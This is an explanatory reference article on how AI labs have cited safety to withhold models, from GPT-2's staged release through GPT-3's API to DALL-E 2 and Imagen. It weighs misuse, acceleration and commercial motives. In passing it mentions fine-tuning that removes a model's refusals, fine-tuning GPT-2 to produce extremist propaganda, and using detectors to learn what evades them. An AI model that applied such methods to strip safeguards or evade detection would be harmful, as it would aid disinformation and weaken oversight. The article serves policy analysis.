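# How AI labs have used safety as a reason to withhold models, papers and outputs, from GPT-2 to 2026

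## What AI labs withhold and how their reasons can be tested

In February 2019 the American developer OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it was concerned that they could be used to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Since then artificial intelligence (AI) companies have given safety as a reason for withholding models, research papers, technical details and whole products. Even when this reason is sincere, it can be hard to verify, because much of what would help a criminal would also help a competitor.

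### What a lab can keep back

Most of the cases concern large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text how to continue a passage, and can therefore answer questions or write software. What a model learns is stored as a set of numbers called its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, to suit a minority language or the drafting of medical notes. Fine-tuning can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Having the weights also avoids the cost of training, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts at around $6 million in rented computing for Meta's Llama 2 models.

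An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its release cannot be undone. Hosting sites can take the files down, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already made. Most commercial developers therefore offer API access instead, where people use the model over the internet while it runs on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor use, tighten the filters or end access. Staged release and restricted release fall between these arrangements and total secrecy. In a staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps and studies the effects between them. In a restricted release, only chosen organisations or vetted users get the model.

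Training code helps a well-funded group repeat the training. Training data lets outsiders trace a bias to its source, look for copyrighted material, and check whether the training set included questions from a published test, which would inflate the model's score. Figures for a model's architecture (its internal design) and compute (the amount of calculation used in training) show a rival what to build and what it will cost. A research paper explains the idea behind a method. The chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes while working towards its answer, helps users find where an answer went wrong, but it also helps competitors with distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. A lab can also keep a finished product from the public, so that nobody outside can use or test it, or conceal that a model exists. If the model's existence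 is concealed, governments lose the chance to prepare, and rivals don't learn that such a model is possible.

Who gains from a disclosure depends on what is disclosed. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the largest gains go to people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. A scientific insight helps highly skilled groups that were already close to finding it. Code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

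### The possible reasons

Two of the reasons labs give for withholding work concern harm that others could do with it. Misuse risk is the risk that people will use a model for purposes such as fraud, hacking or weapons work. Acceleration risk is the risk that publishing a method will help others develop AI faster, before safety work is ready.

Labs have both safety and commercial reasons to fear the theft of model weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of the machines that run them, points out that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, and that a competitor who obtained it could serve it at negligible cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists the same loss of intellectual property alongside the danger to the public if a thief stripped out the safeguards and redistributed the model at scale. The 2026 safety report identified no confirmed,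 publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

The remaining reasons have nothing to do with safety:

- Competition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) records the remark of some observers that the industry turned secretive just as its models became economically useful.
- Legal exposure. A list of training sources is a gift to plaintiffs. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, count training data among the subjects on which companies disclose least, and mention the $1.5 billion that the developer Anthropic paid to settle one lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*.
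- Serving cost. A large model may be too expensive to run for everyone who wants it.
- Embarrassment. The results may simply be weak.
- Publicity. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its power.

A lab can have several of these reasons for one decision, so finding a commercial motive does not refute a safety motive. A more useful test is whether the lab would have withheld the item without the safety reason. A company that sells a model by subscription would almost certainly withhold the weights anyway, however sincerely its staff worry about misuse. When customers are waiting for a finished product, the company has a commercial reason to release it, so safety concerns are a more likely explanation for withholding it, unless the company lacks the chips to serve those customers.

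### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders?

Sincere concern about misuse isn't enough to decide whether to publish, because publication also informs the people who defend against misuse. After the dispute over GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe wrote a paper to work out which effect is larger. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they could apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and what it would take to spread it.

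By this test, publishing a software flaw after warning the software's maker tends to favour defence. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret gives little protection. Several of OpenAI's critics in 2019 applied this reasoning directly to text generators.

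Shevlane and Dafoe think it fits badly there, because fake text exploits people's habit of assuming that a person wrote what they read, and no update can patch that. They compare it to a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and it would be a serious loss if they no longer could. Advising readers to distrust everything would make them doubt true reports too. Automatic detection also has limits. A University of Washington team built Grover, a fake news generator, to study the threat. The team found that articles that had already slipped past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many such articles. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring everyone's calls.

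A fix can also be impractical. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace such lock systems worldwide by hand.

The paper tentatively concludes that publication worsens security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. It reasons from examples without measuring harm, and it leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of openness. Its conclusion also doesn't apply equally to every ability. When a model's dangerous skill is finding software flaws, those flaws can be patched, as in computer security, and vulnerability disclosure became a guide to release again in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

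### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it: name the threat and the likely attacker, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, show evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could counter it, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

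"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed the added risk of open models for two threats and reached different conclusions. It found that they added considerable risk of sexualised images of real people, because users could tune them to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop. It judged the added risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, but assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. That judgement now looks dated, since the 2026 safety report describes AI agents that find previously unknown flaws. The paper also warns against treating closed release as safe by default, since the safeguards on an API can fail too, and this point has held up better.

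The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) reported a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. The disagreement has since moved to the baseline. A new model may add a great deal to what people could do before modern AI but almost nothing to what they could do with last month's models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say which baseline they mean. The choice matters because small increases compound. If each of ten releases raises a risk by 5 per cent over the previous level, the total rises by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), though no single release looks alarming. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

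Some companies have gone further, with safety frameworks that, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Shevlane and Dafoe had already rejected that kind of argument for research papers. They argued that a scientist who expects another group to publish anyway should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, more bluntly calls the concept an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. This is a good objection to using marginal risk to justify releasing a model. It is weaker when the question is whether secrecy protects anyone, because a lab prevents very little harm by withholding what the public can already download elsewhere.

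### Openness and the race between developers

Acceleration risk needs a separate argument because it involves no attacker. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made one while most leading labs still published freely. If competitors all have the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. A developer with a narrow lead cannot pause without losing it. Suppose, Bostrom writes, that making a very advanced system controllable takes six months of work after the system is otherwise complete. In a close race, a less careful team would overtake the one that does this work. A safety mechanism that slows the system down would also put its developer at a disadvantage.

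Bostrom expected a marginal increase in openness to have only a modest effect on the pace of AI progress. He was more worried that openness would narrow the gap between developers. Secrecy therefore improves safety only if the leading lab uses its lead to work on safety, and a lab that cites acceleration risk should be able to show what it did with the time.

He treated openness as a set of separate choices and did not recommend secrecy for all of them. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, so long as it did not reveal too much else. Outside experts might correct a developer's optimism about the safety of its own system, and openness makes it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI. He also considered a lab that starts open and closes later. It would gain the early benefits of openness, but openness that it can reverse is not a credible promise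 to share. Openness does not prove that a lab is altruistic either, because researchers like to publish and letting them do so helps the lab recruit.

### Five checks, and what each motive predicts

This reference uses five checks of its own to test a stated safety reason:

1. Does the lab name the threat?
2. Does the withheld item bear on that threat?
3. Does the lab apply its rule consistently, to its other models and to similar items?
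4. Has it set a condition for ending the restriction?
5. Has an outsider checked the claim?

The first check overlaps with Kapoor and colleagues' opening step, but their framework assesses how dangerous a release would be, while the checks test whether a company's conduct fits its explanation. A lab can pass all five and still have acted for money, or fail one for a legitimate reason, such as that a precise description of the threat would instruct attackers. The checks therefore work best alongside a comparison of how a lab would behave under each motive.

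| Motive | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Misuse risk | The lab shares the item with vetted researchers and defenders, accepts lost revenue, and relaxes the restriction when defences improve |
| Acceleration risk | The lab hides methods from all other developers, still publishes safety techniques, and avoids launches that would spur rivals |
| Theft | The lab spends heavily on security and limits staff access to the weights, but has no need to hide test results |
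| Competition | The lab hides harmless details too, and times its releases against rivals |
| Legal exposure | Silence centres on training data and follows the course of lawsuits |
| Serving cost | Access widens as computing gets cheaper, and ability to pay matters more than the user's purpose |
| Embarrassment | No outsider gets to test the model, and it appears later in improved form or not at all |
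| Publicity | The lab announces the danger loudly, gives little detail, and releases widely soon afterwards |

Suppose a lab cites the danger of propaganda as its reason for not saying how many parameters, or weights, its new language model has. A propagandist who wants a thousand false news articles needs a capable model, instructions that get past its refusals, and accounts to spread the results. With API access, he can produce the articles without knowing the parameter count. If he has the weights, he can get the count from the files. If he has neither, knowing the count doesn't help him produce the articles. The lab has named a threat, but the count is irrelevant to it, so the explanation fails at the second check.

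A rival developer could use the number. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The rival can then estimate what the training cost and how large a model it must build to match the result. If the lab had cited acceleration risk instead, its reason would have held up better under the second check, because the number does help other developers. But those developers are also the lab's competitors, so a lab worried about acceleration and a lab protecting its business would both withhold the number. Other evidence could help distinguish the two motives, such as whether the lab published the same number for its earlier models, whether it stopped when it began to charge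 for access, and whether it shares the number in confidence with independent safety researchers who have nothing to sell.

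## GPT-2 and its staged release, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019 in a blog post titled *Better language models and their implications*. In the same post, it declined to release the model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Over the next nine months, OpenAI released the model in four sizes, the largest in November.

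The staged release broke with custom. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research and reports that the field expected researchers to put their software online promptly when they published a paper. Other scientists could then confirm that a model performed as its makers claimed, and build on it. GPT-2 is easier to examine than most later cases because OpenAI published its evidence along the way and eventually released the model.

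### The announcement

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. The model could continue almost any passage in the same style, sometimes for a page or more. But OpenAI reported that a good sample took a few tries, that the text was reasonable only about half the time even on popular subjects such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

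OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2, the sampling code (the program that draws text from a trained model) and a technical paper. It withheld the larger models' weights, the dataset and the training code. It listed four malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

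OpenAI didn't claim that withholding the model would prevent any of this for long, and it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the work. It expected its decision to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It also didn't justify the decision by the risk of speeding up AI development. It wrote that nobody could control research of this kind without slowing AI progress as a whole. It published a paper on its method, so a well-equipped laboratory could read how OpenAI had built GPT-2 even though the full model wasn't available to download.

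The policy behind the decision was older than GPT-2. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI had written that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter dates from the spring of 2018; Clark (2018) called it recently published in testimony to a committee of the US Congress on 18 April. OpenAI's founders had also discussed becoming less open in private emails from 2016. OpenAI quoted the Charter sentence in its February post and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early instance of such concerns. The sentence is so broad about which concerns would count that OpenAI could cite it for almost any later decision not to publish.

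### "Too dangerous to release"

In its post, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. The post did not include the phrase "too dangerous to release", by which many people remember the episode.

The press gave a more dramatic version. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI emailed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, and a wave of reports about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on 14 February. The Next Web noted that embargoes are ordinary practice. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had told reporters that the company did not naively expect to stop bad actors by withholding the model, but that somebody had to start the conversation.

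OpenAI still bears some responsibility for the impression it left. It gave selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration of the model it was withholding (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). It also hand-picked the samples it published, though it disclosed this in a footnote and said it thought they were not too unrepresentative. Readers who saw only the samples and the headline would have formed a higher opinion of GPT-2 than those who read the list of its failures. The comparison with GPT-2 came up again in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

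### Four releases in nine months

When OpenAI decided in February 2019 to withhold the full GPT-2 model, it had not set a release schedule. In May it decided to release the versions in stages, from smallest to largest. In the meantime it would give the two largest versions to selected partners in AI and security research.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters as first stated | Corrected figure | What OpenAI published with it |
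|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | Sampling code and a technical paper |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a first analysis of detection |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | A technical report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million | A detection model and a model card |

The two columns of figures describe the same models. OpenAI explained in the notes accompanying the code that its original counts "were wrong due to an error", and that readers might therefore have seen the small model described as 117M and the medium one as 345M. OpenAI likewise wrote of a 762M model in May and released it as 774M in August. Sources from 2019 use either set of numbers, depending on when they were written.

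OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing the medium model in May. It believed the risk of misuse was substantially lower than for the full model, and that many others could already train something similar. It also listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish their own copies, what experts advised and the demand for good uses. It set no thresholds for these factors and said it remained uncertain about some of them.

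By August, OpenAI had a firmer plan and expected to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model changed its mind. Neither did, and it published the full model in November. Other developers had already released larger models by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

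### What the partners found

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, says the delay was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Four institutions studied the models under OpenAI's sharing arrangements. Cornell University examined how easily generated text fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use it. The University of Texas at Austin studied detection, and the University of Oregon studied bias.

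Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72 per cent found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person generated the samples and periodically selected some to show readers, since a disinformation operation would probably work the same way. The 72 per cent therefore measures how convincing GPT-2's articles are when a person selects them, not how convincing they would be if the model ran unattended.

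Cornell researchers later asked readers to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each model has about twice the parameters of the one before, but the first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI wrote that the small second gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

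This is an argument from marginal risk, with OpenAI's own August release as the baseline. Measured from the May release, the gain is 0.84 points, and most of it came from a model that OpenAI had already published when it reported the comparison. The score also rates only finished articles and doesn't record how many attempts each one took, although in May OpenAI had singled out the *ease* of getting coherent text as the full model's advantage.

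To test GPT-2's potential for deliberate abuse, researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned it on material from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The resulting models wrote synthetic propaganda for each position. The researchers showed that extremists could misuse GPT-2 this way, but not that any had. Their finding is directly relevant to the decision to withhold weights, because a group that has the weights can fine-tune them in private.

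Detection was the weakest part of the defence. In August OpenAI judged that a detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to work. Existing methods reached the low to mid-90s, and did worse when the generator had been fine-tuned. OpenAI's own detector, published in November, caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text.

An accuracy of 95 per cent is too low when generated posts are rare, because most of the posts flagged will be by real people. Suppose a social network receives a million posts, 10,000 of them from a text generator. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds would flag 9,500 generated posts and 49,500 real ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be by real people. At 99.9 per cent, it would flag 9,990 generated posts and 990 real ones, which a team of moderators might be able to handle. OpenAI concluded that detectors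 needed support from human judgement, public education and metadata (information about a post other than its text, such as the account behind it).

OpenAI's technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), sorts potential abusers by skill and resources, from curious amateurs to people able to build a spam tool to state-backed groups with long-term plans. OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the company attributed the discussion to the publicity around the launch. By November, it had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

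That finding deserves only moderate weight. The 774M model had been public for less than three months and the full model was not yet public, so nobody could have observed misuse of the version that worried OpenAI most. State-backed groups also do not usually discuss their plans on open forums. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

People still found the text convincing, the model could be fine-tuned to produce extremist text, and detection fell short of the standard OpenAI had set in August. These results don't show that defences had caught up by November. The arguments for release were that the model's text was only slightly more credible than its predecessor's, there was no visible misuse, and others had published comparable models.

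### The copies

OpenAI had predicted that others would reproduce GPT-2, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Most kept their copies private. Two student projects better show what reproducing the model required.

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, published *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* under the name ConnorJL. He wrote that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project, mostly in April and May. The expensive part was about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, which a Google programme for researchers lent him free of charge and without a formal application. He announced that he would release his full-size model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but then changed his mind.

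Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did publish theirs. Their model, OpenGPT-2, appeared in August, soon after OpenAI's 774M release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of training it at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google had again donated. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of the fake news generator Grover and rebuilt the dataset by collecting the pages that Reddit users had linked to, much as OpenAI had described. They reported similar perplexity to OpenAI's model on most test collections. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower score is better.)

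The students concluded that delaying a release works as a security measure only if the model is hard to copy, and two beginners had copied this one. They also concluded that publishing a large language model would help people trying to detect generated text, because such models were the best tools available for the task.

On the first point they were largely right. Their experience shows that the work took little expertise, but it did take $50,000 of computing, which Google paid for. A government propaganda office could easily find that sum, but a small-time spammer probably could not. OpenAI had claimed only that it would limit who copied the model *first*, and for about six months no full-size copy was public. But staged release, as Shevlane observes, depends on coordination, and a single group outside the arrangement can end it. In this case the group was students who had free hardware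 from Google and had made no promises to anyone.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built the text generator Grover, argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that the best detector of a generator's text is the generator itself. A detector built on Grover told Grover's articles from human-written news with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the strongest detectors built on other models. The team concluded that developers should release strong generators publicly, although in May it held back the large versions of Grover.

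OpenAI's results partly support the argument that releasing a model's weights helps researchers detect its output. The company found that detectors were more accurate when trained on the output of larger models, and in November it gave detection as a reason for releasing the full model. But a defender can train a detector on a generator's output without having its weights, and in May OpenAI had already published roughly 250,000 samples for each model and setting, including the models it was withholding. The argument for releasing weights is stronger for fine-tuned models, because their output differs from the published samples and researchers have to fine-tune a model to study it. OpenAI gave the University of Texas team access for that work, which helped the team it had chosen but no other researchers. Adversaries can also use a detector to learn what escapes detection, as OpenAI acknowledged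 when it published its own.

### The dispute over publication norms

Reactions in 2019 were roughly split between people who saw a smart precaution and people who saw a publicity stunt, as MIT Technology Review (2019) described that August. Nolan recalls that many academics thought the alleged danger was overblown or disingenuous, and that one AI publication printed an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

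Some of the criticism was more about science than security. Outsiders could not confirm what GPT-2 did because they lacked the weights, and they could not tell how closely their copies resembled it because they also lacked the dataset and training code. The Brown team tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers with questions about the model and its evaluation. Leahy had to guess at training details that OpenAI's paper had left out. These obstacles affected researchers who were not among the chosen partners, and most of these researchers posed no threat to anybody.

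Critics charged that OpenAI had exaggerated GPT-2's danger and that others could easily replicate the model. Milder versions of these criticisms are compatible, since the model could be modestly useful to abusers even if withholding it would not keep it from them. The evidence from 2019 fits this view fairly well. The strong versions are hard to hold together, because copies of a feeble model would do little harm, while if dangerous copies were inevitable, the danger was real and the objection is to OpenAI's remedy.

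OpenAI's defence rested more on setting a precedent than on GPT-2 itself. In February it hoped that its experiment would serve as a case study, and in August it argued that the problems of large models would grow over time. By this reasoning, it was worth practising caution on a model where mistakes would do little harm. Other developers followed for a while. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided in May not to release the large version of a model based on GPT-2. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345M-parameter version of its text generator in the summer and pointed out that this matched the size of the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. The Partnership on AI, a forum for companies and non-profit groups to discuss AI practice, held a dinner on the question in the spring and later started a project on publication norms with OpenAI.

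These norms were voluntary, and OpenAI proposed strengthening them through changes in process. In its technical report, it recommended frameworks for weighing the trade-offs of publication, shared ways of analysing risk, and better channels between organisations. On the last point, OpenAI noted that it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation about an unreleased model, and that such talks meant speaking candidly about proprietary systems.

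*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warned that when the developer chooses who gets early access, auditors might fear losing that access if they share unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make the choice instead. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that staged release provoked debate and was still a recommended tactic, and notes that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years between stages.

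OpenAI has since changed its account of the episode. In March 2025 it described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, and linked this to an old assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would arrive in a sudden leap. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, who took part in the release decision and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to this account. Brundage wrote that none of the caution was based on expecting a sudden leap. He considered the staged release fully consistent with the company's current policy of releasing systems step by step and learning from their use, and he feared that the new account would make people demand overwhelming proof of imminent danger before acting on a concern.

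The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. The February post concerns fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam, and its reasoning does not require a leap to general intelligence. OpenAI did say it was practising for more powerful models, which agrees with part of its later account, but it expected the problems to grow gradually.

Clark has been more critical of the original judgement. In an anniversary essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he wrote that forecasts of AI risk tend to come true at some point if they rest on a good understanding of the technology, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting timing, scale and severity. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. Computing costs also fell quickly. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for about $20, according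 to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024). OpenAI had released that model on the first day, so the figure does not show what it would have cost to reproduce the withheld one, but it suggests how temporary a barrier cost is.

### How the stated reason holds up

OpenAI identified the threat well. It listed four harms in its first post and later distinguished between kinds of attacker. But it never estimated how much more harm those attackers could do with GPT-2 than they already could with cheap human writers, the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues later asked for.

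The weights are clearly relevant to the threat, as Middlebury's propaganda models showed. The dataset and training code are less directly relevant, since they help people build a copy. Withholding them made some sense while OpenAI was trying to delay copies, though OpenAI had described how it chose the pages, which made the dataset fairly easy to rebuild.

The consistency of the staged release is harder to judge. OpenAI applied the same procedure to each model size in turn. But in May it said that one reason to release the medium model was that others could train similar systems. By the end of August that reason applied even more strongly to the full model, since anyone could download the Brown copy, yet OpenAI waited until November. Partner research was still coming in, which may justify part of the wait. But OpenAI also said that it kept to its schedule after larger models appeared because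 it wanted to complete a demonstration of staged release. In those last months, the delay served more to set a precedent than to prevent misuse.

OpenAI at first set no condition for ending the restriction and promised only to discuss it again in six months. Its August plan was better because it listed the kinds of evidence that could stop the release. But OpenAI still did not specify what credibility score or amount of misuse would be enough, so an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the results.

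Outsiders checked the claim more thoroughly than in many later cases. Four institutions studied the models before the full release, and some of their results made the decision to publish harder to justify. But OpenAI had chosen these partners and reported much of their work in its own posts and technical report. More independent testing came after November, when anyone could examine the full model.

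A wish to shut out competitors explains little of the nine-month delay, because OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, published the method, and lent the model to outside researchers. Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive. OpenAI briefed journalists and showed hand-picked samples, as a company seeking attention would, and it closed its announcement with an invitation to apply for jobs. But publicity alone would hardly have required nine months of published studies, several of which made the model look less formidable than the headlines had.

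The dataset is the exception. In November OpenAI released code and weights, but its post did not announce the release of the full training data or give a reason for withholding it. Once the weights were public, releasing the data could have added little to the four harms. Researchers who wanted the data turned to OpenWebText, the Brown students' reconstruction. In April 2023 people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). OpenAI may have withheld the original because of copyright worries or to keep an advantage, but its 2019 posts offer no evidence for either.

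## GPT-3, image generators and voice models, 2020 to 2024

On 11 June 2020, seven months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI opened an API to sell access to a much stronger model, GPT-3, without releasing its weights. GPT-3 was the largest model behind the API, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The first group of customers could adapt the models with their own examples. OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

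### Three reasons for an API

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of a download. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so expensive to run that few organisations other than large companies could have used the weights, while an API would make them accessible to small businesses. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse through an API, which it thought "inherently safer" than publishing a model "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

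GPT-3 was indeed expensive to run. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, its weights take up about 350 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3 for the full GPT-2. This explains why small customers would want an API, but not why OpenAI withheld the weights from universities and companies that had the hardware. It could have published the weights and sold access as well. Years later, in a comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI discussed its motives for the API and quoted the passages on revenue and misuse, but not the one on cost.

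OpenAI also took practical steps to control misuse. It reviewed each customer's application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with abuse. It considered tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially risky, and preferred designs with a person checking the output, limits on length, or active monitoring. It promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign), which were similar to the harms it had listed for GPT-2. A spammer with GPT-2's weights could generate fake reviews on his own computer without anyone knowing, but to do so with GPT-3 he had to get an application approved, probably by lying about it, and then avoid detection.

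OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support. After almost two years of running the API, the company reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". A developer that can't predict how people will abuse a model has good reason to keep the ability to respond. OpenAI also said that basic safety research significantly benefited the commercial usefulness of AI systems, so it had a business reason to do some of this research too.

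Outside researchers had less access to GPT-3 than to the full GPT-2, because only people whom OpenAI admitted could use it. OpenAI started an academic access programme with a very small number of researchers, and by September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants.

### The Microsoft licence and the GPT-3 paper

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Other customers could still use the model through OpenAI's API. Microsoft (2020) described the licence as exclusive and as an opportunity to expand the AI platform on its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft had built the supercomputer OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and Azure hosted the API.

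Concern about misuse would explain why OpenAI was selective about who got more than API access, but not why only one company could have it. Another large cloud provider with similar security would hardly have been more likely than Microsoft to help spammers, but it would have competed with Microsoft. The risk of accelerating AI development could in principle justify keeping a model from all developers except one, but OpenAI did not cite that risk for GPT-3, and it had already told other developers a great deal about how to build such a model.

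The GPT-3 paper, from May 2020, disclosed the model's size (175 billion parameters), its training data mix and the compute used. About 60 per cent of the training mix came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The rest came from pages linked on Reddit, two collections of unidentified books and English Wikipedia. The paper reported 300 billion tokens of training and about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which matches the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³). A well-funded rival therefore knew roughly what to build and how much computing it would take. In 2020 OpenAI cited misuse as a reason to withhold only the weights, where that argument is strongest.

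The argument does fairly well at first against the five checks. OpenAI named the threats, and the weights were relevant to them because anyone who had the weights could skip the review. The argument does worse on consistency. The paper describes eight sizes of GPT-3, and the smallest had 125 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the GPT-2 model that anyone could already download. OpenAI withheld the weights of the small versions too. A wish to protect a product line explains that decision well, but misuse and running costs do not.

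OpenAI said it would broaden access over time, but it set no condition for releasing the weights. The Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI all had early results from the academic programme, but they were studying the model's potential for misuse, not whether OpenAI needed to withhold the weights to contain it. OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons, and it would probably have withheld the weights of its first commercial product whatever it believed about misuse. The safety argument better explains the review of customers, which took staff time and lost OpenAI some sales.

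### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI gave a small group of trusted users access to DALL-E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Others could join a waiting list. On 18 May Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed that about 30 per cent of the flagged images broke its rules, or at most about 1.5 per 10,000 images overall. This low rate is weak evidence of how the public would behave, because OpenAI had selected these users and asked them not to share realistic images with faces.

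Google was more restrictive with its own image generator, Imagen. It announced the model on 23 May and, as 9to5Google (2022) reported, declined to release the code or a public demonstration. Google Research's *Imagen* explains why Google would not release the model "without further safeguards in place". People could misuse it. Google had trained it partly on LAION-400M, a collection of web images and captions known to contain pornography and racist slurs. Small internal tests suggested that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It also drew people less well than other subjects.

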